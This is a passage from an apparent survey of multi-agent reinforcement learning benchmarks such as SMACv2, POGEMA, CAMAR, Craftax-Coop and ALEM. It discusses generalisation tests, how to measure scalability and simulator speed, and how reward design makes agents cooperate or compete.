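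- Without memory, MAPPO did significantly worse but still learned reasonable policies.

MAPPO scored almost perfectly with random teams when the units always started in the same places, so random teams alone are not much of an obstacle. The difficulty comes from random positions, and random teams add to it.

SMACv2 tests whether agents generalise to new instances of the same kind of battle. Hardly any two episodes have exactly the same positions, so Ellis and colleagues are right that agents must generalise to "previously unseen settings". But positions are drawn with the same probabilities in training and testing, so Skrynnik and colleagues are also right to object that both take place on the same scenario. A high win rate on SMACv2 is therefore no evidence of how agents would do in new kinds of battle.

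SMACv2 could provide that evidence, since users can change the probabilities with a small piece of code. Researchers could train agents on "reflect" starts and test them on "surround" starts, or make Colossi common only in the test. The Extended Partial Observability challenge does not change the generator.

### POGEMA's city maps

POGEMA does test agents on new kinds of map. Its Out-of-Distribution score applies the formulas of its Performance score to the Cities-tiles maps instead of mazes and random obstacles. Skrynnik and colleagues tuned the general MARL methods on the small Random and Mazes maps, and the Cities-tiles tests change the obstacle layout, map size and number of agents all at once.

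In ordinary MAPF, none of the five general MARL methods solved any city instance, even with 64 agents, the smallest number tested. That includes MAMBA, which had the best Performance score of the five. But an instance counts as solved only if every agent reaches its goal. If each of 64 agents had a 95% chance of arriving, independently of the others, all 64 would arrive in only about 4% of episodes. A method could therefore score zero even if most of its agents reached their goals.

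The lifelong version gives credit for every goal reached and separates the methods better. This is the throughput on the city tiles, in goals per step for the whole team:

| Method | 64 agents | 128 agents | 192 agents | 256 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHCR (planner) | 1.57 | 3.00 | 4.22 | 5.13 |
| Follower | 1.50 | 2.82 | 3.95 | 4.81 |
| MATS-LP | 1.57 | 2.98 | 4.04 | 4.69 |
| QPLEX | 1.47 | 2.67 | 3.61 | 4.22 |
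| QMIX | 1.36 | 2.54 | 3.46 | 4.03 |
| ASwitcher | 1.26 | 2.30 | 3.14 | 3.80 |
| LSwitcher | 1.23 | 2.23 | 3.06 | 3.67 |
| VDN | 1.12 | 2.26 | 2.81 | 2.85 |
| MAMBA | 1.02 | 1.42 | 2.05 | 2.46 |
| IQL | 1.10 | 1.94 | 2.32 | 2.37 |

With 64 agents, MAMBA reached 65% as many goals as RHCR, and QPLEX reached 94% as many. With 256 agents, these shares fell to 48% and 82%. MATS-LP was ahead of Follower with up to 192 agents and slightly behind with 256, but the difference at 256 is well within the margin of error.

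Surprisingly, Follower and MATS-LP came much closer to RHCR on these unfamiliar maps than on the familiar kinds. The city tiles are probably easier in one respect, because they are less crowded. On them, 256 agents take up only 6% of the cells, whereas 64 agents take up 15% to 22% on the small maps. Most of the learned methods also had guidance from the full obstacle map, so a good score is only weak evidence that a policy could find its own way through new surroundings.

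The score also can't measure how much unfamiliarity alone lowers performance. No method in the comparison trained on city tiles, so nobody knows how well QPLEX, for example, would have done on them with that training.

Episodes with fewer agents can also be unfamiliar to a learned method. SCRIMP, which lets agents communicate, was the best learned method on the crowded ordinary-MAPF maps. With a single agent on a large city map, it needed 756 steps on average, against an optimum of 180. DCC, which also uses communication, needed 190. Skrynnik and colleagues suggest that single-agent episodes may be out of distribution for SCRIMP.

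### CAMAR's three tiers

Pshenitsyn and colleagues include this distinction in CAMAR's rules, which define three tiers based on 12 map settings. Six settings have random obstacles and six have mazes. Each setting has 8 or 32 agents and one of three levels of obstacle density or connectedness.

| Tier | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | One setting | The same setting, with new start and goal positions |
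| Medium | One setting | All 12 settings |
| Hard | Any maps except the street maps | Street maps, with different numbers of agents |

The street maps come from MovingAI, the public collection that also supplied POGEMA's city maps.

On the Easy tier a method only has to solve the problem it trained on, and Pshenitsyn and colleagues say this tier doesn't test generalisation. The Medium tier trains on each of 12 settings and tests on all 12, which gives 144 combinations. In 12 of them the setting is the same, in 60 the kind of map is the same but the density or the number of agents differs, and in 72 a policy trained among random obstacles has to solve mazes, or the reverse. Pshenitsyn and colleagues describe this tier as a test on similar maps with other agent numbers and obstacle densities, which doesn't cover the last group. An average over all 144 mixes three levels of difficulty, so reporting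 the groups separately would be more informative.

This may also affect the CAMAR success rates, such as MAPPO's 83% among random obstacles. Pshenitsyn and colleagues report 5,184 evaluations, which is exactly 144 for each of the three training runs of 12 learned methods. The success rates therefore probably include tests on settings the policies had not trained on. If so, MAPPO's lead reflects some ability to generalise, and its success rate on its own training settings is probably higher than 83%.

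The Hard tier is the closest to a real deployment, but the paper gives no scores for it. The tier's rules also let researchers choose their training maps, so two groups could use the same algorithm and get different scores because one trained on a better mixture of maps. That is reasonable for comparing how well finished systems cope with streets, but not for comparing how well algorithms generalise. *MARL-BattleGrounds* also has held-out maps, along with endgame scenarios.

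### A new world in every episode

The Doom benchmark COMRAD includes a map generator, DoomGen, which Nguyen and colleagues built to vary the layout within each scenario. This stops agents from relying on one memorised map. New DoomGen layouts are still the same kind of map, though, so a test of broader generalisation would need maps from another source.

Craftax-Coop takes the idea much further. It extends Craftax, a single-agent survival game in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights through nine floors of increasingly difficult enemies. Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Craftax*, first turned this game into Craftax-MA, which allows any number of agents, and then into Craftax-Coop, which has three agents with fixed roles:

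- Only the Miner can make pickaxes and place torches.
- Only the Forager can hunt, harvest crops and fetch water.
- The Warrior does double damage and is the only one who can make swords of stone or better.

The agents depend on one another in every world. To make a stone sword, the Warrior has to request stone, and the Miner has to hand it over within ten steps. The team shares a reward whenever an agent completes an achievement for the first time in an episode.

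Al Omari and colleagues trained IPPO, MAPPO and PQN (a form of Q-learning, combined here with VDN) three times each, for a billion steps per run. The final scores were similar, with MAPPO slightly behind, although it learned fastest at first and traded the most. MAPPO's Warriors learned to make stone swords, while PQN's never did. On Craftax-MA, MAPPO earned less than 15% of the maximum reward with any number of agents.

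The agents see new worlds throughout training, so their low scores show that they never learned the game well, not that these methods generalise badly. Al Omari and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of exploration and cooperation, and to the long delay between an action and its consequences. For instance, an agent that doesn't drink loses health only many steps later. When the researchers added a reward for keeping up food and water, MAPPO's score rose noticeably. Measuring a generalisation gap would require a few thousand fixed training worlds and a separate set of test worlds.

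### Generating the teamwork as well

In Craftax-Coop the map changes but the required teamwork doesn't, since the Warrior always needs the Miner's stone. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents can exploit such recurring patterns. Its benchmark, ALEM, extends Craftax-Coop and also generates new coordination requirements in each episode. For each suitable target, such as a rock or an enemy, it sets how many agents must act and whether they must do so at the same step or one after the other within a short time. Some targets give no reward without teamwork, while others give a small reward to a single agent and a larger one to a group.

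Roles are less strict than in Craftax-Coop. Any agent can try any task, but a non-specialist succeeds only with probability $1-\alpha$. The value of $\alpha$ also sets the overall difficulty, at 0.3 for Easy, 0.6 for Medium and 0.9 for Hard. A higher $\alpha$ shortens the time allowed for handovers and makes a task more likely to need the whole team. The world layout doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so researchers can compare difficulties on identical maps.

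The paper compares trained MARL teams with 13 large language models that had no training in ALEM, a hand-written script that sees the full state, and three of the researchers. These are some of the scores, as percentages of the maximum reward, with the last column counting only the rewards for coordination.

| Team | Easy | Medium | Hard | Coordination, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best MARL method, 100 million steps | 15.1 | 14.2 | 9.4 | 5.6 |
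| Best MARL method, 1 billion steps | 21.4 | 19.9 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 | 18.6 | 15.4 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Average of 13 language models | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Script with full state | 31.1 | 28.3 | 11.4 | 17.0 |
| Three people, one session each | 26.6 | not tested | 22.1 | 18.9 |

The human score on Hard comes from 455 of the 10,000 possible steps, because the session had a two-hour limit. After three billion steps, the best MARL method reached only 18% on Hard. The trained agents never completed any construction tasks, which require a team to gather materials, make tools and then build together.

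ALEM again tests the MARL teams on new instances of the same kind, though with more variety than Craftax-Coop. The agents can see what each target requires, so they have to learn to read the requirements but don't have to discover them in each world. Training a team at $\alpha = 0.3$ and testing it at $\alpha = 0.9$ on the same layouts would cleanly test whether it can adapt to stricter teamwork requirements.

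The language models face a different test, because everything in ALEM is new to them apart from what they know about Craftax and similar games. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from February 2026, matched the trained teams on Hard. The language models do get the rules in writing, which helps a great deal. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, scored 8.8% on coordination with the full instructions, but only 0.7% when Tessera and colleagues gave it the Craftax rules without ALEM's coordination rules and cues. The trained agents had to work out the same rules from a billion steps of trial and error.

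## What does it mean for a benchmark to scale to many agents?

Craftax-Coop and ALEM put three agents in a team, and SMACv2 at most 20. Other benchmarks offer hundreds or thousands of agents, and their papers usually call this scalability. The word covers four quantities that are easy to mix up. POGEMA has figures for all of them:

| Quantity | Question | Example from POGEMA |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | How many agents can the simulator hold? | A million on one map |
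| Speed | How many steps does the simulator compute per second? | 56 with 1,000 agents, 0.07 with a million |
| Running time | How much longer does a method take when there are more agents? | The planner RHCR slows down faster than the number of agents grows |
| Score | How well does a method do when there are more agents? | Each IQL agent reaches 46% fewer goals in a group of 256 than in a group of 64 |

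Capacity and speed are properties of the simulator, while running time and score also depend on the method that controls the agents.

### How many agents fit

Skrynnik and colleagues tested POGEMA's capacity with agents that moved at random on a map of 3,072 by 3,072 cells. With a million agents, the simulator took almost three minutes to set up an episode and about 15 seconds for each step. At that rate, the million steps on which they trained QMIX would take more than five months.

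MAgent, a 2018 platform for many-agent learning, comes with six fixed scenarios. In the largest, Gather, up to 495 agents compete for food. The others are mostly team battles and chases. POGEMA's feature table marks MAgent "no" for "more than 1,000 agents", which fits these scenarios but doesn't show how many agents the engine could handle on a larger map.

*Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes Neural MMO as an environment for up to 1,024 agents, but the competition it reports on, Neural MMO's best-known test, used 128.

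The JAX version of Overcooked has a tick in the same column, which is surprising because its standard kitchens have two cooks and the original Overcooked has a cross. The tick may be there because JaxMARL, the collection that contains the JAX version, can run thousands of kitchens at the same time. But each kitchen is still a separate problem with two cooks.

### What counts as a step

Hawili and colleagues timed MARL-BattleGrounds, their benchmark of five-a-side battles, on one RTX 5090 graphics card. With 1,024 games in parallel, the simulator computed 50,416 game steps per second, or about 504,000 agent steps per second, since ten agents act in every game step. The agents chose random legal actions, so no neural network had to run, and the timing excluded the program's initial compilation.

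| What ran on the card | Parallel games | Game steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with random actions | 32 | 4,919 |
| Simulator with random actions | 1,024 | 50,416 |
| Recurrent MAPPO while learning | 1,024 | 29,878 |
| Full training runs of IPPO and MAPPO | 512 | about 16,000 to 19,000 |
| Full training run of QMIX | 768 | about 12,600 |
| Full training run of PQN with VDN | 768 | about 10,100 |

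The rates for full training runs are based on the hours each method took for 250 million game steps, including regular test games. A graphics processor does the same calculation for many games at once, so running 32 times as many games raised the total speed about tenfold, although each game ran more slowly. Total speed was still rising at 1,024 games, the largest number tested. On the same card, MARL-BattleGrounds runs at half a million or ten thousand steps per second, depending on the unit and what the timing includes.

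The choice of unit can even change the direction of a result. Flavin and Sen (2026), in *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine*, present a simulator in which up to 20 agents search a map for hidden people. It runs on an ordinary processor rather than a graphics card. These are its peak speeds, in millions of steps per second:

| Hardware | 1 agent | 5 agents | 10 agents |
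|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, 16 cores | 34.0 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Server, AMD EPYC | 12.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Laptop, 4 cores | 5.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The falling numbers suggest that these are steps of the whole environment. If so, going from one agent to ten cuts the laptop's speed by more than three quarters, but the number of agent steps per second more than doubles, from 5.5 to 12.4 million. The paper's abstract gives 7 million steps per second for ten agents on the desktop, but the detailed table gives that figure for five agents.

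Generating the random actions took between a third and half of the time in these tests, so the simulator is faster than the speeds in the table. A faster simulator would hardly speed up training, though. In a PPO run of ten million steps, the simulator took about 10 of the 400 seconds (2.5%).

Comparing speeds between papers is therefore risky. Skrynnik and colleagues compare POGEMA with STORM, one of the environments in JaxMARL. On one A100 graphics card, STORM runs 2,480 steps per second with one copy of the environment, 175,000 with 100 copies and 14.6 million with 10,000. POGEMA reaches 3.1 million observations per second on a 32-core processor, counting one observation per agent. With 64 agents in each environment, that is about 48,000 environment steps per second.

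The same caution applies to Gigastep, a simulator that runs on graphics processors and whose 2023 paper has "one billion steps per second" in its title. In a battle with 20 agents, a billion agent steps would be 50 million game steps. Gigastep's tasks include tagging, hide-and-seek and following waypoints, with different kinds of agents and unequal teams. The paper compares PPO only with hand-designed bots, so it documents Gigastep's speed much better than how well different methods learn on it.

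*PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) runs many copies of a market in parallel, with many agents in each. It simulates five kinds of electricity market. In one, 1,200 households with solar panels and batteries trade with each other every 15 minutes. This market runs at 27,929 environment steps per second, or about 33.5 million household decisions per second. That speed includes running the network that chooses the households' actions, but not training it. Raising the number of parallel markets from 64 to 1,024 left the total speed unchanged, so the graphics card was already fully used at 64.

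### How running time grows

POGEMA's Scalability score compares how long a method takes on the warehouse map with two different numbers of agents, $n_1$ and $n_2$:

$$\text{Scalability} = \frac{\text{runtime}(n_1)/\text{runtime}(n_2)}{n_1/n_2}$$

Suppose a method takes 10 seconds for 32 agents and 20 seconds for 64. With $n_1 = 64$, the score is $(20/10)/(64/32) = 1$, so time grew in proportion to the number of agents. If the method took 40 seconds for 64 agents, the score would be 2. The paper doesn't specify whether $n_1$ is the larger or the smaller number of agents. With $n_1 = 32$, the 40-second case would score 0.5 instead of 2, so a reader needs to know the order to tell whether a high score is good.

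The formula also ignores how slow a method already is with few agents. Suppose one method takes 60 seconds to start and then 0.1 seconds per agent. It needs 63.2 seconds for 32 agents and 79.2 for 192, which gives a score of 0.21. Another method needs 1 second for 32 agents and 6 for 192. It is more than ten times as fast at both sizes but gets a worse score of 1. Something similar probably happened with MAMBA, which was slow even with few agents but scaled better than the other learned methods in ordinary MAPF. Skrynnik and colleagues suggest that the reason was the fixed overhead of running its large network.

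In lifelong MAPF, the running time of most methods grew almost linearly with the number of agents, because each agent makes its own decision and doubling the agents roughly doubles the work. RHCR's running time grew faster. It has to plan collision-free paths for the whole group over the next few steps, and the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of agents. There are 2,016 pairs among 64 agents and 18,336 among 192.

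A method whose runtime grows more slowly as agents are added can still take longer overall. MATS-LP, which simulates the neighbours' moves separately for each agent, scaled better than RHCR, but an average warehouse episode took 767 seconds of computing with MATS-LP and 80 with RHCR. Follower took 3.2 seconds and QMIX took 1.2. Central planning can also be fast. LaCAM, which plans for all agents at once like RHCR, scaled best of all the methods in ordinary MAPF. It needed about 1.1 seconds for an average warehouse episode, compared with 0.7 for QMIX and 78 for SCRIMP.

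### How scores change

A team's total throughput usually rises with more agents, because more agents can reach more goals. Dividing by the number of agents shows how much they get in each other's way. These are the goals each agent reached in a 256-step episode on POGEMA's city tiles:

| Method | 64 agents | 256 agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHCR | 6.3 | 5.1 | −18% |
| Follower | 6.0 | 4.8 | −20% |
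| QPLEX | 5.9 | 4.2 | −28% |
| VDN | 4.5 | 2.9 | −36% |
| MAMBA | 4.1 | 2.5 | −40% |
| IQL | 4.4 | 2.4 | −46% |

As agents are added, throughput per agent falls even for RHCR, a planner with a complete view, because there is more traffic to avoid. It falls more for the other methods. Going from 192 to 256 agents raised the whole team's throughput by 0.91 goals per step with RHCR, but by only 0.05 with IQL.

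In SMACv2, by contrast, Ellis and colleagues found no real change in difficulty as the number of agents grew, as long as the enemy had no extra units. When both armies grow together, each unit still fights the few enemies near it, so a battle of 20 against 20 can resemble several small battles side by side.

### What many agents add besides computation

The number of agents within an agent's view can matter more than the number on the map. With POGEMA's usual 11 by 11 view, an agent sees about seven others when 256 agents are spread evenly over a 64 by 64 city tile, but as many as 26 when 64 agents share a 17 by 17 map. The smaller group is more crowded and probably has the harder coordination problem. Even in the test with a million agents, each agent would have seen only about a dozen others.

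Crowding changes the task when a strategy that works for one agent stops working because others use it too. Pan and colleagues measured this with a battery schedule that charges from 11:00 to 15:00, when solar power is cheap, and discharges from 18:00 to 22:00. A single household following it gained about €1.13 per day. The gain shrank as more households adopted the schedule, because they raised the midday price and lowered the evening price. Once about 210 to 240 of the 1,200 households followed it, those households lost money.

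The best outcome therefore needs some households to use the schedule and others not to. IPPO led some households to trade this way when each had its own network, but none did when they all shared one. Sharing a network is a common way to handle large numbers of agents, so a method can scale well in computation and still miss solutions in which agents behave differently from one another.

Having many agents also makes it hard to tell which of them earned a reward, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. In POGEMA, the team reward is the share of agents that reach a goal in a step. Suppose each agent reaches a goal in 2% of steps, independently of the others. In a team of eight, an agent's own arrival adds 0.125 to the reward, while the other agents' arrivals make the reward vary with a standard deviation of about 0.046, so the agent's contribution stands out. In a team of 256,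 its arrival adds only 0.004, less than half the standard deviation of about 0.009 caused by the others, which makes it harder for the agent to learn from the reward.

Individual rewards remove this noise but can hide gains that need many agents to change together. In another of PowerMarketJax's markets, power stations are paid for keeping capacity in reserve. No single station could gain more than £0.08 million per day by raising its reserve price. When all 66 raised theirs to £150 per megawatt-hour, they gained £9.05 million per day between them. The learned policies earned only £0.56 to £3.69 million more than honest bidding. (Customers would presumably prefer that the stations never found out.)

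IMP-MARL tests large teams of agents that plan inspections and repairs for the parts of a structure. Together, the agents have to keep down both the cost of maintenance and the risk that the whole system fails. They don't move around or block one another, so if a method gets worse as the team grows, credit assignment is a more likely cause than crowding. The benchmark's designers built it to evaluate how cooperative methods scale, so it tests how score changes with team size more directly than a simulator that is merely fast.

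### Replacing the crowd with a distribution

Mean-field games replace a finite number of agents with a distribution $\mu$, where $\mu(x)$ is the share of the population in state $x$. Each agent is too small to affect $\mu$, so it only has to respond to the population as a whole. At an equilibrium, $\mu$ is the distribution that results when every agent follows the same policy, and no agent can do better by switching to another. The usual score is exploitability, the most that one agent could gain by deviating, which is zero at an equilibrium.

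Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench-MFG*, collect several such games. In the Beach Bar game, people choose places on a row of seven positions with a bar in the middle. The reward is

$$r = -c_1|a| - c_2|x - 3|^2 - \alpha\,\mu(x)$$

where $a$ is the move, $x$ is the position (the bar is at 3) and the last term is the cost of a crowd. Take $c_2 = 5$ and $\alpha = 10$ as an example, and ignore the cost of moving. If 70% of people are at the bar and 10% are one position away, the reward is $-7$ at the bar and $-5 - 1 = -6$ next to it, so some people will prefer to move.

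In another game, Kinetic Congestion, the crowd physically blocks movement. The chance of entering a cell falls as the share of agents in it rises, and it reaches zero at a fixed capacity. Agents have to reach a corner of a 5 by 5 grid, but in the equilibrium one method found, all the agents stood still.

These games have no number of agents to increase, so the scaling test increases the number of states instead, from 10 to 400. At 400 states, several standard methods still had an average exploitability below 0.001, while a new swarm-based method, MF-PSO, had about 5.3. Magnino and colleagues interpret MF-PSO's result as a limit of searching directly among policies when there are many states.

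Mean-field benchmarks test crowding cleanly, but they leave out problems between particular agents. When two robots meet in a narrow corridor, one of them has to back up. A mean-field distribution gives the share of robots in each cell but doesn't identify which robot is blocking the other.

### The Neural MMO competition

In a competition that Chen and colleagues organised at the IJCAI conference in 2022, 128 agents in 16 teams of eight shared a map of 128 by 128 tiles. Agents had to find food and water to survive and could fight each other or computer-controlled characters. After 1,024 steps, each team received points for four tasks: exploring, gathering, getting equipment and defeating other players. A team could earn 4, 10 or 21 points per task and needed only one successful agent to earn them, which rewarded specialisation.

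Entries could play against fixed opponents in three stages of rising difficulty, and had to do well enough in one stage to reach the next. Those that passed the first stage could also enter matches between 16 teams, each from a different participant. Some entries that ranked high in the first or second stage lost their lead against other participants, which Chen and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the fixed opponents. Because every episode also used a new map, the competition tests generalisation to new worlds and new opponents together.

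The competition was a much weaker test of generalisation to more agents, because every match had 128. Each entrant controlled only eight of them and could use a single policy that saw all eight agents' observations. This is closer to central control of a small team in a busy world than to decentralised control of 128 agents. The competition drew more than 1,600 submissions. The top five teams used methods ranging from hand-written rules to pure reinforcement learning, and all beat the organisers' best trained team. This is good evidence that ordinary methods with careful engineering can handle a busy world, but it doesn't show that they could coordinate a hundred teammates.

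### Training with eight agents and running with 256

Skrynnik and colleagues could run QMIX, QPLEX, VDN and IQL with 256 agents after training them with eight because all agents share one network and each uses only its own input. QMIX and QPLEX also have mixing networks that depend on the whole team, but they need these only in training.

Scores on the city tiles could therefore fall because a method cannot coordinate 256 agents, or because it can but never met heavy traffic in training. Eight agents training on a map of about 16 by 16 cells fill 3% of it and each see about three others at a time, so they have little reason to learn habits that help only in dense traffic, such as keeping to one side of a corridor or avoiding a popular route. Follower has a built-in penalty for busy routes, which Skrynnik and colleagues offer as the reason it does well with 256 agents.

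Training directly with large groups would help to separate these causes, but the early attempts failed, possibly because of credit assignment, too little training, or settings that suit small teams. A more informative experiment would train policies in teams of 8, 32 and 128 agents, on maps whose area grows with the team so that each agent has about the same number of neighbours. It would then test each set of policies with 128 agents on the same maps. If the policies trained with 8 agents did as well as those trained with 128, the number of agents alone would matter little. Repeating the test on smaller maps would show the effect of crowding. Skrynnik and colleagues list training with large populations as future work.

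## How does the reward decide whether agents cooperate or compete?

The last column of POGEMA's feature table, "Induced behavior", labels each environment as cooperative, competitive or mixed. Despite the column's name, these labels describe the reward, not how agents behave. Agents that share a reward can still get in each other's way, and agents can learn to help one another even when their rewards are separate.

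### One game, three rewards

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give typical payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. A designer can keep this game and still train the players on different rewards (player A's is listed first):

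| Choices | Own payoff | Average of both payoffs | Own payoff minus the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0, 4 | 2, 2 | −4, 4 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 4, −4 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

- With their own payoffs as rewards, the players have mixed motives. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both therefore defect and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by cooperating.
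- With the average, the game is cooperative. Cooperating now earns 1 more whatever the other does, so both cooperate and get 3.
- With the difference, the game is competitive, and the rewards always sum to zero. Both players defect again, but this time no other outcome would be better for both of them.

### Is a social dilemma cooperative or mixed?

Skrynnik and colleagues call social dilemmas "a key example of cooperation". Their example of mixed behaviour is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same players meet repeatedly. The prisoner's dilemma is also a social dilemma, so it fits both categories.

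Leibo and colleagues use a precise test. Let $R$ be the payoff for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $S$ for cooperating alone and $T$ for defecting alone. A game is a social dilemma if

$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S, \qquad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S.$$

The third condition means that mutual cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other. The last condition requires a reason to defect, which can be greed ($T > R$) or fear of a partner who defects ($P > S$).

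| Game | $R$ | $P$ | $S$ | $T$ | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | No | Yes |

If two players share one reward, $T$ and $S$ are equal. Since $R$ must be larger than $S$, it is also larger than $T$, so there can be no greed. Fear can remain, because a team may be stuck with a poor joint choice that neither player can improve alone. Any dilemma that involves greed therefore needs separate rewards, and "mixed" is the right label for it. Skrynnik and colleagues probably meant that researchers use social dilemmas to study cooperation, which is true.

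"Mixed" can also mean that an environment supports more than one type of task, which is how Agents Lab uses the word. MPE has this label in both sources, but the label doesn't show whether a particular MPE task has mixed motives. Level-Based Foraging is "mixed" in Agents Lab and "cooperative" in POGEMA's table. POGEMA itself is labeled "mixed", although its paper's title calls the pathfinding cooperative. Both descriptions can be right, since POGEMA supports individual and shared rewards.

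SMAC's learning agents share one reward, so their problem is cooperative. SMAC has the label "mixed/cooperative", perhaps because its scenarios are battles, but the enemy is scripted, which makes it part of the environment for the learning agents.

### MPE's competitive tasks

MPE shows how much the reward matters, because all its tasks use the same particles and landmarks. Some have a shared reward, and four set agents against each other:

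| Task | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | Slower predators chase a faster prey around obstacles | Each collision rewards the predators and penalises the prey |
| Physical deception | A team and an adversary look for a target landmark that only the team knows | The team gains if one member is close to the target and the adversary is far away; the adversary gains by being close |
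| Keep-away | Agents head for a target while adversaries, who have to guess which landmark it is, push them away | Each side's reward depends on its distance to the target |
| Covert communication | Alice sends Bob a message, using a key that only they know, and Eve listens in | Alice and Bob lose reward if Eve reconstructs the message |

Not all of these competitive tasks are zero-sum. In the version of physical deception that Agents Lab describes, the team's reward is $e - d$ and the adversary's is $-e$, where $d$ is the distance from the target to the team's nearest member and $e$ is the distance from the target to the adversary. These rewards add up to $-d$, so the team can gain by moving closer to the target without reducing the adversary's reward. In predator-prey, the prey also loses reward for leaving the visible area, but the predators don't gain any.

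The competitive tasks also require teamwork. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, MADDPG teams learned to cover both landmarks in about 94% of physical deception episodes, so that the adversary couldn't tell which was the target. With DDPG, a similar method without a central critic, one agent went straight to the target and the adversary followed it.

When agents compete, their scores depend on the opponent. MADDPG predators caught DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey 10.3 times. The difference could come from better predators, worse prey or both, so catch counts from papers that used different prey can't be compared.

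The winning method can also depend on the task. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) matched MADDPG against MATD3, a variant with two centralized critics. MATD3 won in keep-away, physical deception and predator-prey, while MADDPG won in covert communication, where adapting quickly to the adversary helps.

### Google Research Football

Football can have any of the three labels. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) provides two rewards. The "scoring" reward gives a team $+1$ for a goal and $-1$ for conceding one, so the two teams' rewards sum to zero. Goals are rare early in training, so the "checkpoint" reward adds 0.1 the first time a team has the ball in each of ten regions on the way to the opponent's goal, up to a total of 1. If two learning teams both used this reward, a 0–0 draw in which each passed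 through all ten regions would give both of them $+1$, so the game would no longer be zero-sum, even though the rules of football would be the same.

Whether teammates cooperate also depends on who gets the reward. Suppose a player has a 20% chance of scoring with a shot, while a teammate would have a 50% chance after a pass. If the whole team gets a reward of 1 for a goal, passing is worth 0.5 to the player and shooting 0.2. If only the scorer gets it, passing is worth nothing to the player, so the player should shoot. Researchers can write these rewards themselves, so a paper that tests on football needs to state which reward it used.

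By default, only one player on the team learns at any time, and simple rules control its teammates. The opponent is a scripted bot whose reaction time sets the difficulty. Kurach and colleagues ran their tests in this single-agent setting. After 500 million steps, two of their three methods could beat the medium bot, but none had a positive score against the hard bot without the checkpoint reward. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) points out that multi-agent studies at the time lacked standard settings and measures, which made their results hard to compare.

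If several agents share a reward and play against a built-in bot, the problem is cooperative, as in SMAC. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) notes that trained agents can replace the bot. If the other team learns too, the problem becomes competitive, and results against a single opponent are a poor measure of skill. Hawili and colleagues cite a football agent that learned to beat a frozen earlier agent by training against it, but played poorly against the built-in bot.

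### Behaviour that the designers didn't ask for

Kurach and colleagues removed an action for switching control to another player in defence because the agents used it to leave the play to their scripted teammates.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) found in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* that competition under Hide-and-Seek's simple objective produced six phases of strategy, each of which pressured the other team to adapt. For example, one team learned to build shelters from movable boxes, and the other then learned to get over the obstacles with ramps. POGEMA's table lists the environment as competitive, but many of these strategies also required teammates to coordinate.

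A team's reward is a poor measure of progress in such a game. If hiders learn to build shelters and seekers then learn to use ramps, both teams have improved, but their rewards may be back where they started. Baker and colleagues therefore propose measuring skills by fine-tuning the trained agents on other tasks. They compare these agents with agents that start from scratch and with agents trained by intrinsic motivation, which needs no opponent.

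Hawili and colleagues found that teams in MARL-BattleGrounds learned an unwelcome strategy of hiding at home. The rules already discouraged this, since a kill scores two points instead of one if the victim dies in the strip at its own end of the map. But hiding can still make sense for a weak team, because a game is a draw if neither team reaches 20 points within 300 steps. If fighting would win the team 30% of its games and lose it 70%, then fighting is worth $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average, while a draw is worth 0.

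The researchers changed the training reward so that each agent loses 0.002 for every step it spends in its own strip. An agent that hides for a whole game therefore loses 0.6, which makes hiding worse than fighting even for the team in this example. The researchers also added a penalty for dying in one's own strip and a bonus for killing an enemy in the enemy's strip. The official result is still zero-sum, so it now differs from the training reward.

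The point margin can make hiding look better than fighting. A team that fights and loses 14–20 has a margin of $-6$, but a team that hides and trails 0–3 when time runs out has a margin of $-3$. Hawili and colleagues therefore report kills and deaths beside every margin. As training went from 40 million to 250 million game steps, their teams' kills rose from 6–13 per game to 16–19 while deaths fell or stayed level, which is good evidence that the teams had learned to fight.

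### Sequential social dilemmas

Cooperating is a single action in the prisoner's dilemma, but in most real situations it is a pattern of behaviour that takes many steps and some skill. Leibo and colleagues call a game that models this a sequential social dilemma, and they built two of them on a grid.

In Gathering, two players earn 1 for each apple they collect, and the apples grow back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player who is hit twice leaves the game for a while. The attacker earns nothing directly for this but has all the apples to itself until the other player returns. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey animal. Either can catch it alone, but the reward is higher if both are nearby when it is caught.

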